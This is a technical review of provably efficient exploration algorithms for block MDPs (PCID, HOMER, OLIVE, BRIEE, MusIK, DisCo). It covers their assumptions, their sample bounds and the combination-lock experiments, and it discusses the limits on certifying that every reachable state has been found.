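Some methods learn a representation with a one-step inverse model, which predicts the agent's action from the observations before and after it. The representation only has to keep the details that reveal the action. Misra and colleagues construct a block MDP that starts in one of two states, s1 or s2. Action a1 leads to s3 or s4, and action a2 leads to s5 or s6. Either s3 or s4 reveals that the action was a1, so an optimal predictor can merge them, and it can likewise merge s5 with s6. It can also merge s7 and s8, the two states of the last level.

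The last merger is the harmful one. A policy that takes a1 in s1 and s3, and a2 in s2 and s6, always ends in s7. This policy earns the full reward for reaching the merged label, so the search may stop with it and never visit s8.

PCID's regression merges the same pairs. It can't separate s1 and s2 because nothing comes before them, and it then uses their merged label in its prediction target at the next level. HOMER's classifier receives the previous observation itself, so an early merger does not spread in this way.

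PCID still works in this example because its policies act on labels and so can't exploit the difference between s1 and s2. The same restriction makes it fail in another example, where the agent must take different actions in s1 and s2 to reach the good states at the next level. A policy that acts on observations reaches them with probability 1, but one that acts on PCID's labels does so with probability at most 1/2. In a chain of k such stages, this bound falls to 2^−k.

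PCID's theorem assumes that the starting state is not random, so the examples don't contradict it. Adding a single artificial state before s1 and s2 would not make the algorithm work, because these states would then have equal backward vectors and violate γ-separability.

Misra and colleagues also reject bisimulation, which groups observations whose actions lead to the same groups with the same probabilities. Without rewards, putting every observation into one group satisfies this definition. They also give an example where an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input, ignores the state. All of these are worst cases for methods built like HOMER, and the same representations may work in other algorithms or environments.

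### The hundred-level lock

For their experiments, Misra and colleagues built an environment called the diabolical combination lock, with 100 levels and ten actions. Each level has two good states and one bad state, which correspond to the live and dead states in Du and colleagues' lock. Episodes start in either good state with equal probability. Each good state has only one right action, which leads to either good state of the next level with equal probability. The right action at the last level gives a reward of 1, but in the 2019 version a wrong action on the way gives a reward of 0.1 half the time, which encourages a learner to fail early.

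Random actions find the large reward with probability 10^−100. Memorising a sequence hardly helps, because the right actions differ between the two good states at about 90 levels, and a fixed sequence has the right action at each of those levels with probability one half. The agent sees a 128-dimensional vector that encodes the state and the step, with Gaussian noise added and a rotation applied so that no single coordinate reveals the state.

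Decodability holds only approximately because the observations contain Gaussian noise, whose variance the paper gives as 0.1. With that much noise, even the best decoder would confuse the two good states about once in 80 observations, and only about a third of episodes could reach the end without a mistake. HOMER's final policy consistently earned the full reward in the 2020 runs, so the actual noise was probably smaller.

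The 2019 comparison allowed each algorithm up to 10 million episodes to find a policy worth half the optimum. HOMER succeeded at every length up to 100 levels. A2C and PPO, two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms that explore mainly by acting randomly, failed beyond three levels and collected only the small reward. With random network distillation, which adds a bonus for observations that look unfamiliar to a trained network, both solved 25 levels but not 50. PCID failed at every length.

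PCID fails on the lock because the two good states are equally likely after every right action, which makes their backward vectors identical and γ equal to 0. HOMER also gives the two states one label, but its policies can still take a different action in each.

The 2020 version changed the rewards to 5 at the end and a small penalty for each step between good states, making the optimal return 4. Over five runs with 100 levels, HOMER needed a median of 6.54 million episodes to reach a mean return of 2 with N = 2, and 6.70 million with N = 4. It failed with N = 1, as expected from the theory, since one label can't separate good states from bad. Misra's blog post *HOMER* (2020) lists this kind of diagnosis as an advantage of provable algorithms, because if one keeps failing, at least one of its assumptions must be false, and the developer can look for it.

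These figures are far below the bound, whose first term alone is about 5 × 10¹⁰ episodes for this lock with N = 3, ignoring constants. Much of the reduction comes from a shortcut. Before running PSDP in full, the implementation tries to extend a policy from the previous level by one step, reusing the classifier's data, and keeps the result if it reaches the target almost every time. With the 2019 settings of two labels and 20,000 episodes per batch, full PSDP would have needed nearly 200 million episodes. The shortcut works well on the lock because a correct policy reaches the good label with certainty at every level. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about environments where the best policies can't be built by extension, which PSDP is designed to handle.

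Misra and colleagues also recovered a latent model by giving two observations the same state only if φ_F and φ_B both group them together, and then counting transitions. In the 2019 run, this made one mistake in 100 levels, merging two states that the data could have separated. The mistake didn't affect HOMER, which never plans with the model, but it would matter to anyone using the model to bound a probability of failure. In the 2020 version, the estimated transition probabilities were off by at most 0.03, which is 300 times the one-in-ten-thousand failure rate that a safety specification might allow.

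## BRIEE and MusIK: exploring when some states are hard to reach

HOMER has to find every latent state, even one that no reward depends on. If even the best policy reaches some state only once in a million episodes, the factor 1/η_min³ in HOMER's bound is 10¹⁸. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs*, object that nobody can guarantee or verify a minimum probability of reaching each state. Their algorithm, BRIEE, doesn't need such a minimum, and neither does MusIK, which Mhammedi and colleagues published a year later.

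### How one missed state spoils later levels

PCID and HOMER collect the data for each level by running the policies they built for earlier levels. Suppose none of the policies for level 5 reaches state s. The data for level 6 then contain no transitions out of s, so the learner has no basis for choosing an action there and may miss states that can only be reached through s. If it does, the data for level 7 will lack transitions out of those states too.

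States that are each very rare can matter together. If a policy visits each of 50 states at level 5 with probability 0.01, and all of them lead to the same state z, the policy reaches z half the time. A learner that misses all 50 may never reach z. Losses in the probability of reaching a state can also multiply across levels. If each level's policies reached their states only half as often as the previous level's policies made possible, that probability would shrink by a factor of about a million over 20 levels.

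If each state can be reached with probability at least η_min, the learner can make sure it reaches every state with probability at least η_min/2 before moving to the next level. According to Mhammedi and colleagues, nobody knew before MusIK whether a level-by-level method could work without this assumption. Earlier methods that worked without it relied on optimism.

### OLIVE: eliminating value functions

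An optimistic learner acts on the most favourable hypothesis that still fits its data. The resulting policy is good if the hypothesis is right, and otherwise following it produces data that show where the hypothesis is wrong. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into the algorithm OLIVE (Optimism Led Iterative Value-function Elimination).

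OLIVE starts from a finite class of N candidate functions f(x, a). Each is a guess at the total reward the agent will collect if it sees x, takes action a and acts optimally from then on. The guarantee is simplest if the class contains the true function. Each candidate f defines a policy π_f, which takes the action with the highest value of f.

The true function is consistent from one level to the next: its prediction at level h equals, on average, the reward at h plus its prediction at h + 1. The average Bellman error measures how far a candidate is from this:

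E(f, π, h) = E[f(x_h, a_h) − r_h − f(x_{h+1}, a_{h+1})],

where the agent follows π before level h and π_f at levels h and h + 1. OLIVE repeats the following loop:

1. It picks the surviving candidate that predicts the highest reward from the start of the episode, and runs that candidate's policy.
2. It estimates the candidate's Bellman error at every level. The errors over all levels add up to the predicted reward minus the reward the policy actually earns. If the sum is small enough, OLIVE stops and returns the policy.
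3. Otherwise it picks a level with a large error and runs the policy again, with a random action at that level. It uses these episodes to estimate the error of every surviving candidate there, and discards those whose error is too large.

With high probability, OLIVE never discards the true function, so the candidate in step 1 has a predicted reward at least as high as the optimal reward. If the candidate's policy earns close to that prediction, the policy is close to optimal.

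The number of latent states limits how many rounds the loop can run. In a block MDP, E(f, π, h) is the sum over states s at level h of d^π(s), the probability that π visits s, times f's average error in s. With exact estimates, every surviving f has E(f, π, h) = 0 for each policy π that OLIVE has already used to eliminate candidates at level h. If a new optimistic candidate has a non-zero sum for its own policy, that policy's visit probabilities can't be a linear combination of the earlier ones. With S states at a level, this can happen at most S times, so a lock with 20 levels and three states per level takes at most 60 rounds of elimination. Jiang and colleagues extend the argument to noisy estimates, and they call the dimension that replaces S in the general case the Bellman rank.

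OLIVE can ignore rare states because the error in each state s is multiplied by its visit probability d^π(s). A state that no policy reaches more than once in a million episodes therefore has almost no effect on any sum. If the total reward per episode is at most 1, OLIVE needs on the order of S²AH³·log N/ε² episodes.

OLIVE needs a lot of computation because it has to go through the candidates one by one. For a lock with 50 levels, three states per level and four actions, a table of values has 600 entries. If each entry can take ten values, there are 10⁶⁰⁰ tables, even for a known decoder. The sample count stays moderate because it depends on the logarithm of this number, which is only about 1,400. Jiang and colleagues name the amount of computation as OLIVE's biggest drawback and report no experiments. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Dann and others that OLIVE is intractable even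 when the agent sees the states directly.

### Bonuses for rarely seen labels

Learners that see the states can use a form of optimism that takes less computation, a bonus for actions they have seldom tried, as in the Q-learner that Du and colleagues ran. A learner cannot count visits to hidden states, so Rep-UCB, a 2022 algorithm by Uehara, Zhang and Sun, estimates a decoder and computes the bonus from its output.

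A bonus deals with rare states much as OLIVE does. Suppose a state carries a bonus of 2 because the agent has never visited it, but no policy reaches it with probability above 0.001. The bonus adds at most 0.002 to any policy's planned reward, so the agent has little reason to try to reach the state.

Rep-UCB needs on the order of 1/ε² episodes, but it also learns how each latent state generates observations. The user must supply a class of candidate models that contains the true one, as well as the decoder class. If the observations are camera images, the model has to capture details such as textures and shadows, although the agent only needs to know where it is. Zhang and colleagues designed BRIEE to keep Rep-UCB's exploration bonus without requiring this model class.

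### BRIEE: testing a decoder with a rival

BRIEE (Block-structured Representation learning with Interleaved Explore Exploit) works on all levels at once. In each round, it runs its latest policy to collect two new transitions for every level h. For the first, the agent follows the policy until level h, where it takes a random action. For the second, it follows the policy until level h−1 and takes random actions at levels h−1 and h. BRIEE then learns a new decoder for each level from all the transitions collected so far.

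The bonus for observation x and action a is α/√(λ + n), capped at 2, where α and λ are parameters and n is the number of stored transitions with the same label and action. BRIEE plans a new policy for the reward plus the bonus, working backwards from the last level, and starts the next round. After the last round it returns a random mixture of all its policies. If an early decoder is wrong because the data missed some states, BRIEE can correct it using better data from later rounds.

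BRIEE trains its decoder using the fact that, in a block MDP, the latent state and the action determine the distribution of the next observation x′. For any real-valued function f, the average of f(x′) after taking an action in x therefore depends on x only through its latent state. If the decoder is correct, a table with one number per decoded state and action can predict this average. If the decoder is wrong, there is some f for which no such table is accurate. BRIEE therefore searches for a function f, called a discriminator, that the current decoder predicts poorly.

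In the diabolical combination lock, for example, let f be 1 if x′ comes from a good state and 0 otherwise. If a decoder merges two equally common good states whose right actions differ, its best prediction of f is 0.5 for each of these two actions. For each action, the true value is 1 in one state and 0 in the other, so merging them adds 0.25 to the mean squared error. BRIEE uses the states' futures, which differ, whereas PCID uses only their past, which they share.

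The full objective is

min_φ max_f { min_w E[(w(φ(x), a) − f(x′))²] − min_{φ̃, w̃} E[(w̃(φ̃(x), a) − f(x′))²] },

where w and w̃ are tables of predictions and φ̃ is a rival decoder from the same class Φ. The second term is necessary because f(x′) varies randomly even when the state and action are fixed. Without it, the search would favour the noisiest f instead of the one that reveals a mistake. Subtracting the best error that any rival achieves on the same f cancels this noise.

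BRIEE solves the problem by alternating between two steps. It finds the f on which the current decoder does worst relative to a rival, then fits a new decoder that does well on every f found so far. It stops when no f gives an excess error above a small threshold. With neural networks, ordinary gradient methods can carry out both steps. The discriminators f are simple functions of the labels that Φ assigns at the next level, and they include the value functions that planning might produce, so the user does not have to supply a model of the observations. Zhang and colleagues took this objective from an earlier algorithm, MOFFLE, which still assumed a lower bound on reachability.

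### The price of the adversarial search

If Φ contains the true decoder and the total reward per episode is at most 1, BRIEE finds a policy within ε of the best using on the order of H⁹A¹⁴S⁸·log|Φ|/ε⁴ episodes, ignoring other logarithmic factors. This bound doesn't depend on η_min.

Instead of assuming reachability, BRIEE's proof bounds the decoder's error at level h by looking at the latent state and action at level h − 1. The decoder is accurate on average over the stored data, but a new policy may visit states that are rare in those data. The distribution of observations at level h depends only on the latent state and action at level h − 1, so the decoder's error under the new policy can be large only if the policy often visits state–action pairs at level h − 1 that earlier policies rarely visited. There are only SA pairs at that level, and every visit makes a pair less rare, so this can't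 happen in many rounds.

The fourth power of 1/ε comes from the decoder search. After n rounds, the bound on the decoder's mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where ordinary regression would give 1/n. The policy's shortfall is proportional to the square root of this error, so it shrinks as n^(−1/4), and reaching a shortfall of ε takes about 1/ε⁴ rounds. At the ordinary rate, it would take about 1/ε². For ε = 10⁻⁴, the factor is 10¹⁶ instead of 10⁸.

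BRIEE can also explore without rewards if the user sets the reward to zero and keeps only the bonus. It can then plan for any reward that depends on the latent state and action, but the error still shrinks as n^(−1/4).

### BRIEE on the combination lock

Zhang and colleagues tested BRIEE on the diabolical lock with up to 100 levels, using five random seeds. They reused the results of Misra and colleagues for HOMER and PPO with random network distillation. BRIEE and HOMER both solved all 100 levels, but BRIEE consistently needed fewer episodes. An optimistic algorithm that used fixed random features instead of a learned decoder solved no more than 12 levels.

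The comparison probably favours HOMER, because BRIEE had to find the optimal policy while the 2019 HOMER runs only had to earn half the optimal reward.

A second experiment used an environment without block structure, where each observation determined only the probability of each latent state and the environment drew the state from those probabilities. BRIEE's theorem doesn't cover this case, but on a lock with 30 levels BRIEE matched an optimistic learner that received the true probabilities as input. PPO with random network distillation failed completely.

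Zhang and colleagues also changed the reward function so that the agent earned a reward for every good state it entered. BRIEE then solved the 30-level lock about twice as fast as before and used orders of magnitude fewer episodes than PPO. HOMER can't benefit from these added rewards because it explores without using the reward.

None of these environments has a hard-to-reach state. In the standard lock, a policy that always takes the right action enters each good state with probability one half at every level, so η_min is 0.5. The experiments show that BRIEE's decoder training works, but they don't test it with hard-to-reach states, where its theorem differs from HOMER's.

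### MusIK: predicting the action and the rest of the route

MusIK (Multi-step Inverse Kinematics) returns to building a policy cover one level at a time, without bonuses or rewards. Its inverse model can span many levels, while a one-step inverse model uses only neighbouring ones. From the observations at level t and a later level h, it predicts the action taken at level t and which policy the agent followed in between.

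To build the policies for level h, MusIK works backwards from t = h − 1 to t = 1. When it arrives at level t, it already has S partial policies, numbered 1 to S, which start at level t + 1 and run until the agent reaches level h. (At t = h − 1 the agent needs no further actions, so the partial policies are empty.) Each backward step has three parts:

1. In each of n episodes, the agent follows a random policy from the cover for level t, takes a random action a, then follows a partial policy j that it picks at random. MusIK stores a, j and the observations x_t and x_h.
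2. MusIK fits a decoder φ̂ from Φ and a table of probabilities that together predict the pair (a, j) from the labels φ̂(x_t) and φ̂(x_h), using maximum likelihood.
3. For each label i of the final observation, it builds a new partial policy that starts at level t. On seeing x_t, the agent looks up the pair (a, j) that the table makes most probable for φ̂(x_t) and i, takes action a, and follows partial policy j from then on.

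After the step at t = 1, MusIK has S complete policies, which form the cover for level h.

Bayes's rule explains why a model that predicts the past can choose good actions. Let R_j(s_h | s_t, a) be the probability that the agent ends in state s_h if it takes action a in state s_t and then follows partial policy j. Since the agent chose a and j uniformly at random,

P(a, j | x_t, x_h) = R_j(s_h | s_t, a) / Σ R_{j′}(s_h | s_t, a′),

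where the sum runs over all actions a′ and all partial policies j′. The denominator is the same for every pair, so the most probable pair is also the one most likely to take the agent from s_t to s_h. Suppose there are two actions and two partial policies, and the four pairs reach the target with probabilities 0.006, 0.002, 0.001 and 0.001. The predicted probabilities are then 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the best pair stands out even though the target is rare. The probability that s_h emits x_h also cancels, so the best prediction depends on the observations only through their latent states. This is why realizability of Φ is enough.

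One-step inverse models can merge states that the agent needs to tell apart, as in the counterexample by Misra and colleagues. MusIK avoids this by training a new decoder at every backward step. If the agent can reach two states only by different routes, then at the step where the routes diverge, the decoder must separate the two states to predict the pair well.

MusIK needs the index j because labels have no fixed meaning. Partial policy 3 at level t + 1 may target a different state from label 3 in the decoder for level t, so joining policies with equal numbers could send the agent to the wrong state. The fitted table shows which continuation belongs to which target. Under the resulting policies, the agent's later choices can depend on what it saw at level t. Such policies can require tables of size S^H, but MusIK's agent only has to remember one index, which it updates at every level.

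### The theorem and where its factor of a quarter comes from

Assuming only decodability and a class Φ that contains the true decoder, Mhammedi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, MusIK returns a (1/4, ε)-policy cover for every level. For each state s with η(s) ≥ ε, some policy in the cover reaches s with probability at least η(s)/4. The number of episodes is of order

A²S¹⁰H⁴·(AS³ + log(|Φ|H²/δ)) / ε²,

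apart from logarithmic factors. S counts the states of all levels together, so it is 300 for the 100-level lock, and the bound exceeds 10⁴³ episodes before the division by ε². Mhammedi and colleagues call the dependence on S, A and H loose. The advance is in the other factors: η_min is gone and the power of 1/ε is the best possible. Their method is also efficient whenever ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting is efficient for the decoder class.

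The proof has to show that small gaps don't grow from level to level. It adds an imaginary exit to the environment, an extra action that takes the agent to a dead end for the rest of the episode. Then, for a small threshold ε′, it goes through the levels in order. At each level, it marks a state as rare if no policy that follows the exit rules from earlier levels reaches it with probability at least ε′, and it requires every policy to take the exit there. The policies that follow these rules at every level are called truncated. The proof uses them only for comparison, so MusIK never takes the exit and doesn't identify which states are rare.

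The agent visits each rare state with probability below ε′, so truncating there lowers its probability of reaching any later state by less than ε′. The total loss over all rare states is at most Sε′, so the losses add up instead of multiplying.

The proof compares MusIK's policy with π⋆, the truncated policy that is best at reaching a given target state at level h. It replaces π⋆'s choices with MusIK's, one level at a time, and tracks how much the probability of reaching the target falls. In a state that isn't rare, the cover for that level reaches it at least half as often as the best truncated policy can, so MusIK's fit is accurate there and the replacement lowers the probability only slightly. In a rare state, π⋆ takes the exit and never reaches the target, so MusIK can't do worse. With enough episodes, MusIK's policy reaches the target at least half as often as π⋆. The factor of one half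 doesn't compound across levels because the comparison is with π⋆ at every level.

To return to the real environment, the proof sets ε′ = ε/(2S). If the best ordinary policy reaches a state with probability p ≥ ε, the best truncated policy reaches it with probability at least p − ε/2, which is at least p/2. MusIK reaches it with at least half that probability, or p/4. With ε = 0.05 and 300 states, ε′ is below 0.0001, so the 50 states that lead to z, each with probability 0.01, don't count as rare and MusIK has to cover them.

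### Which states the relaxed cover gives up

A (1/4, ε)-cover may miss any state with η(s) < ε, so if ε is too large, it may miss every state at some level. Suppose every action at one level leads to one of 21 states at the next with equal probability. Each of these states has η(s) = 1/21, or about 0.048, so a cover with ε = 0.05 may miss all of them, although the agent always reaches one. For the definition to be useful, ε has to be small compared with 1 divided by the number of states.

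When the goal is a good policy for a given reward, the required tolerance can be calculated explicitly. Mhammedi and colleagues combine the cover with a variant of PSDP, the backward policy search that HOMER uses. With rewards of up to 1 per step, ignoring a state that no policy reaches with probability above ε″ lowers the expected total reward by at most Hε″ at each level. Adding these losses over all states and levels gives a tolerance of ε″ = ε/(2SH²) for a policy within ε of the best. For a 20-level lock with 60 states, this is ε/48,000. Substituting this tolerance into MusIK's bound multiplies it by a factor of order S²H⁴, which the paper's comparison table leaves out. The bound still grows as 1/ε².

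MusIK's theorem also doesn't provide a latent model. The algorithm trains a separate decoder for every pair of levels t < h, or 4,950 decoders when H = 100, and the theorem doesn't bound the error of any of them. A verifier would have to use the cover to collect new data, then fit a decoder and transition table to that data.

### MusIK's experiment

Mhammedi and colleagues ran MusIK on the diabolical lock with 25, 50 and 100 levels, and used PSDP to find the final policy. They counted the lock as solved when the policy earned an average reward of 1 over 50 episodes. For short locks, MusIK, HOMER and BRIEE needed similar numbers of episodes. At 100 levels, they tested MusIK with 1 to 1.3 million episodes, and it needed just over a third as many episodes as HOMER or BRIEE.

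The results for HOMER and BRIEE come from Zhang and colleagues and give the number of episodes after which three of five random seeds succeeded. The results for MusIK cover all five seeds, so the reporting favours HOMER and BRIEE. On the other hand, Mhammedi and colleagues chose MusIK's training settings by its performance on the 100-level lock, though with a seed they left out of the evaluation.

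More importantly, the experiment didn't use the multi-step method. The implementation stopped each backward pass after its first step, at t = h − 1, and took the rest of each policy from one built for the previous level. HOMER's implementation used the same shortcut, which reduces the number of fits from 4,950 to 99. MusIK's model therefore predicted only the last action, from the previous observation and a label for the current one. The results therefore can't support Mhammedi and colleagues' suggestion that the multi-step objective may have practical benefits over other ways of learning a representation. As in BRIEE's experiment, the lock has no rare states, so the experiment doesn't test MusIK's main theoretical advantage either.

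## How to know that every reachable state has been found

The theorems for PCID, HOMER and MusIK guarantee that exploration has found every reachable state, but only under conditions that the algorithms don't check. HOMER's theorem no longer applies if the user sets the floor η above the true η_min or the cap N below the number of groups of states, and nothing in HOMER's output shows this. PCID's sample sizes depend on η_min in the same way. Du and colleagues point out that η_min is positive whenever there are finitely many states and each can be reached, but it could still be extremely small, such as 10⁻³⁰.

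MusIK does not require a minimum probability of reaching each state, but the user must supply S, an upper bound on the number of latent states at any step. It builds S partial policies at each step and searches over decoders with S labels, so if some step has more than S states, the decoder class Φ cannot contain the true decoder.

Cautious guesses for N and η keep HOMER's guarantee valid but increase the number of samples it requires. Doubling N multiplies the first term of the sample bound by 256, and halving η multiplies it by 8, so doing both makes that term about 2,000 times as large. You can't tell from the final policy's reward whether the guesses were cautious enough, because a missing state may not affect the reward.

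### Two locks that look the same

No algorithm can determine these inputs from data. For example, a copy of the stochastic combination lock could differ from the original only in that one action in one live state leads to an extra state with probability one in a million. No policy would reach that extra state with a probability above one in a million per episode.

If the same algorithm runs on both locks with the same random draws, the two runs are identical until the agent falls through the trapdoor, which happens within n episodes with probability at most n/10⁶. So if a procedure correctly reports "all states found" on the ordinary lock 95 per cent of the time after 100,000 episodes, it falsely reports the same on the lock with the trapdoor at least 85 per cent of the time. Reducing the false reports to 5 per cent, while staying correct on the ordinary lock 95 per cent of the time, takes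 at least 900,000 episodes. In general, reliably ruling out an extra state that is reached with probability at most ε takes at least on the order of 1/ε episodes, however the algorithm chooses its actions.

### Seeing a rare state and recognising it

An agent needs the fewest episodes when it already knows the best policy for reaching the rare state. If that policy reaches the state with probability 10⁻⁶ per episode, the probability of missing it n times in a row is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^n, which falls to 5 per cent at about 3 million episodes. If the state hasn't turned up by then, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that this policy reaches it less than once in a million episodes.

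Normally the agent has to find the policy too, which is feasible in an ordinary MDP. *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the learner an artificial reward of 1 for being in a chosen state at a chosen step, as Jin and colleagues do. The learner's visits per episode approach η(s), which yields a confidence interval for η(s). *Beyond No Regret* (2021) groups state-action pairs by how hard they are to reach. Its analysis implies that visiting every pair in a group with reachability η n times takes at most about nSA/η episodes, leaving out logarithms and the episodes needed to learn the policies. With 150 states, four actions and η = 10⁻⁶, this bound is about 600 million episodes for one visit to each pair.

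The agent can measure η(s) for any state it has discovered by rewarding a policy for reaching that state, so it can also find the smallest value among the discovered states. But η_min is the minimum over all reachable states, including undiscovered ones. The agent cannot define a reward for reaching those, so it cannot measure η_min this way.

The general bounds for rich observations are much higher because they grow as 1/ε². At ε = 10⁻⁶ this factor is 10¹², before any factor for S, A or H. Mhammedi and colleagues call the rate optimal based on lower bounds for ordinary MDPs, but those bounds are for finding near-optimal policies, which requires detecting a difference of ε in average reward. Estimating how often a rare state is reached takes fewer episodes. If its probability is η, about 100/η episodes give a hundred visits, which is enough to estimate η to within about 10 per cent. MusIK's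 theorem doesn't settle whether a cover for rich observations could be learned at this 1/η rate.

Finding an extra state takes more episodes when the agent sees images than it does in an ordinary MDP. The agent sees the state itself there, so one visit to a new state is enough to notice it. With images, every observation is new, so a picture from behind the trapdoor doesn't stand out. A decoder that merges the extra state with an ordinary one makes mistakes only on pictures from the extra state, so only those pictures count against it. By the argument that makes sample sizes proportional to log|Φ|, ruling out all such decoders takes on the order of log|Φ| visits to the extra state. If log|Φ| is 1,000, the 3 million episodes become roughly a billion.

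### How much the missing states can add up to

Suppose a run has produced a cover with tolerance ε, and let U be the set of states it gave up. Each has η(s) < ε. The next step is an inference from that definition, not a theorem from the papers. For any policy π,

P(π meets a state in U) ≤ Σ d^π(s) ≤ Σ η(s) ≤ |U|·ε,

where both sums run over the states in U. The bound holds for every policy, including the most dangerous one. If ε is one in a million and at most 50 states are missing, no controller meets a missing state more than once in 20,000 episodes.

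The weak point is |U|, which comes from the user's cap on S, not from the data. Without a cap, the bound guarantees nothing, because a million missing states, each with probability one in a million, could together account for every episode.

In an ordinary MDP, the agent doesn't need to count missing states, because it can observe when it leaves the states it knows. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) uses the fact that a state can be missing only if some transition is missing. If every transition that exists has probability at least p, the SA state-action pairs have at most SA/p transitions in total, and each transition remains unseen after y tries of its pair with probability at most (1 − p)^y. For 600 state-action pairs and p = 0.01, about 1,550 tries of each pair reduce the total chance of missing anything to about 1 per cent. But p is another lower bound that the user has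 to assume.

The same reasoning gives a bound on the probability of leaving the known set without requiring p, though this is again an inference, not a published theorem. Suppose the agent knows K states, has tried each of the KA state-action pairs m times, and has never left the known set. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the chance of leaving is at most ln(KA/δ)/m for every pair simultaneously. The agent must leave the known set at one of H steps to reach an unknown state, so no policy reaches one with probability above H·ln(KA/δ)/m. For a lock with 50 levels, 150 states and four actions, reducing this bound to one in ten thousand with 95 per cent confidence takes about 4.7 million tries of each pair. This is a large number, but the bound does not depend on η_min or the number of missing states.

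### Deterministic transitions

If every action has one fixed result, trying it once shows where it leads. The deterministic version of PCID therefore misses a state only if its regression or clustering fails, which happens with probability at most δ. Determinism implies η_min = 1, so the user doesn't have to supply η_min, but still has to supply an upper bound on the number of states per level and a suitable function class.

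The algorithm assumes that transitions are deterministic, and running it tests that assumption only weakly. It repeats each action sequence on the order of SA times, where S is the number of states per level and A is the number of actions. If an action leads to a different state than usual once in a thousand tries, a hundred repeats will miss this about 90 per cent of the time.

### Autonomous exploration

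Lim and Auer, who posed the problem of autonomous exploration in 2012, replaced the floor with a distance that the user chooses. The agent starts in a state s₀, has an action that resets it to s₀ from anywhere, and gets no reward. A state is L-controllable if some policy reaches it from s₀ in at most L steps on average. The agent must find such states, learn a policy for each, and know when to stop.

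Lim and Auer showed that finding all L-controllable states can take a number of steps exponential in L, because the route to one may lead through states that are not L-controllable. They therefore narrowed the target to the incrementally L-controllable states, which the agent can reach within L steps by a policy that resets whenever it leaves the states already in the set. *Layered State Discovery for Incremental Autonomous Exploration* (Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2023) shows that this set can be built in layers, by starting with s₀ and repeatedly adding every state reachable within L steps by policies that stay inside the current set, until there are no more to add.

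DisCo, an algorithm that Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020) present in *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs*, does this from data. It keeps a list of states it can control and a list of states it has merely seen. In each round, it:

1. Travels to every controlled state and tries every action there a set number of times, adding any new state to the second list.
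2. Drops candidates that no controlled state leads to with an estimated probability of roughly 1/L or more. If the chance of stepping into a state is never above p, getting there takes at least 1/p steps on average.
3. Computes an optimistic travel time for each remaining candidate, the shortest that the data allow.
4. Moves the nearest candidate to the controlled list if its optimistic time is at most L, and otherwise stops.

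DisCo stops when its optimistic estimates of the time needed to reach each remaining candidate state all exceed L. With high probability the true times then exceed L too, so its list contains every incrementally L-controllable state. In simulations on a chain of states, DisCo found all of these states shortly before it could rule out the others and stop.

A probability floor remains, because a state counts only if some controlled state leads to it with probability at least 1/L. But the user sets L, and the certificate remains true even if rarer states exist. DisCo required a cap on the total number of states, though the number of samples it needs grows only with the logarithm of that cap. Chen and colleagues removed the cap, and their algorithm works even with infinitely many states.

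*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Autonomous Exploration and Multi-Goal Stochastic Shortest Path* (Cai, Ma and Du, 2022) gives the first lower bound on the number of steps needed. Chen and colleagues state it as order L·S_L·A/ε², where S_L is the number of states to find and the policies may take up to L(1 + ε) steps. DisCo's upper bound has L³ in place of L. Chen and colleagues' upper bound is linear in L, with an extra factor for the number of states that one action can lead to. L must be at least a million to include a one-in-a-million state, so the lower bound again grows in proportion to one over the probability.

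A verifier can't simply use this set as its list of reachable states, because the set can omit states that the agent can reach with certainty. Suppose the only useful action at s₀ leads to one of ten rooms at random, and every room leads to the same hall. The agent can always reach the hall in two steps. Reaching a particular room takes 19 steps on average, since the agent has to reset after each wrong one. With L = 3, the set contains none of the rooms, and it also excludes the hall, which can only be reached through them. If the system fails in the hall, a verifier that checks only the certified set will miss that failure. The set is useful for controllers that reset as soon as they leave it, but many physical systems have no reset action.

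### From visible states to images

Tarbouriech and colleagues left continuous states and function approximation to future work. No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to have extended the certificate to rich observations, though one may exist. In late 2025, van Vuren and colleagues reviewed the block MDP literature and listed work on near-optimal policies, reward-free learning and regret, but none on autonomous exploration.

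DisCo is hard to use with rich observations because each of its steps depends on recognising an unfamiliar state. The agent must notice that a state is new, count its visits to that state, and reset when it leaves the known set. The decoders of PCID, HOMER and MusIK give every observation one of their existing labels, even when it comes from a new state. If an observation from behind the trapdoor gets the label of a known state, the agent wrongly records that it has stayed inside the known set.

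The problem is permanent if the decoder class is wrong. Suppose a warning light is the only visible difference between a failure state and a safe one, and no function in Φ depends on the light. Every candidate decoder gives the two states the same label, so the number of discovered states stays the same even if the agent visits the failure state a thousand times. Raising N doesn't help, because extra labels can only separate states that some function in Φ distinguishes. The test for leaving the known set also passes, no matter how much data the agent collects.

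Comparing what follows a label under different policies can expose some mergers, because what follows a true latent state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Suppose a label merges a safe state with a failure state, and under the action being tested the failure state always leads to the dead state and the safe one never does. If the failure state makes up 4 per cent of the label's visits under one policy and 0.1 per cent under another, the label leads to the dead state 4 per cent of the time in one dataset and 0.1 per cent in the other. A single state could not produce both rates. The check finds nothing if both states lead to the same labels, as when a robot knocks a glass off a table and drives on as before.

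Even with a perfect function class, data can't establish the number of states. Misra and colleagues take a block MDP with three states and split one in two, so that one part emits 80 per cent of the original state's observations and the other emits the rest. The new environment has four states, but no experiment can distinguish it from the original.

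## What the decoder class costs in samples

A richer decoder class is less likely to leave out the true decoder, but the bounds then call for more episodes.

### What replaced the number of observations

The bounds for PCID, HOMER, BRIEE and MusIK contain no term for the number of observations, because realizability rules out nearly all possible decoders before the agent collects any data. If Φ contained every function from ten-by-ten grey images to ten latent states, log|Φ| would be above 10^240. A linear decoder, which scores each state by a weighted sum of the pixels and picks the highest-scoring state, has only 1,000 weights. At 32 bits per weight there are 2^32,000 such decoders, so a class Φ containing only these has log|Φ| of about 22,000.

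For linear decoders, the sample count still grows with image size, but only through the number of pixels, which is proportional to the logarithm of the number of possible images. A linear decoder for a one-megapixel image has ten million weights, which raises log|Φ| to about 2.2 × 10⁸.

The rest of the reduction comes from assuming that one of these linear functions is the true decoder. A user who doubts this can use a neural network instead, for which log|Φ| is about 2.2 × 10⁷ with a million weights and a thousand times larger with a billion.

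### The published bounds in numbers

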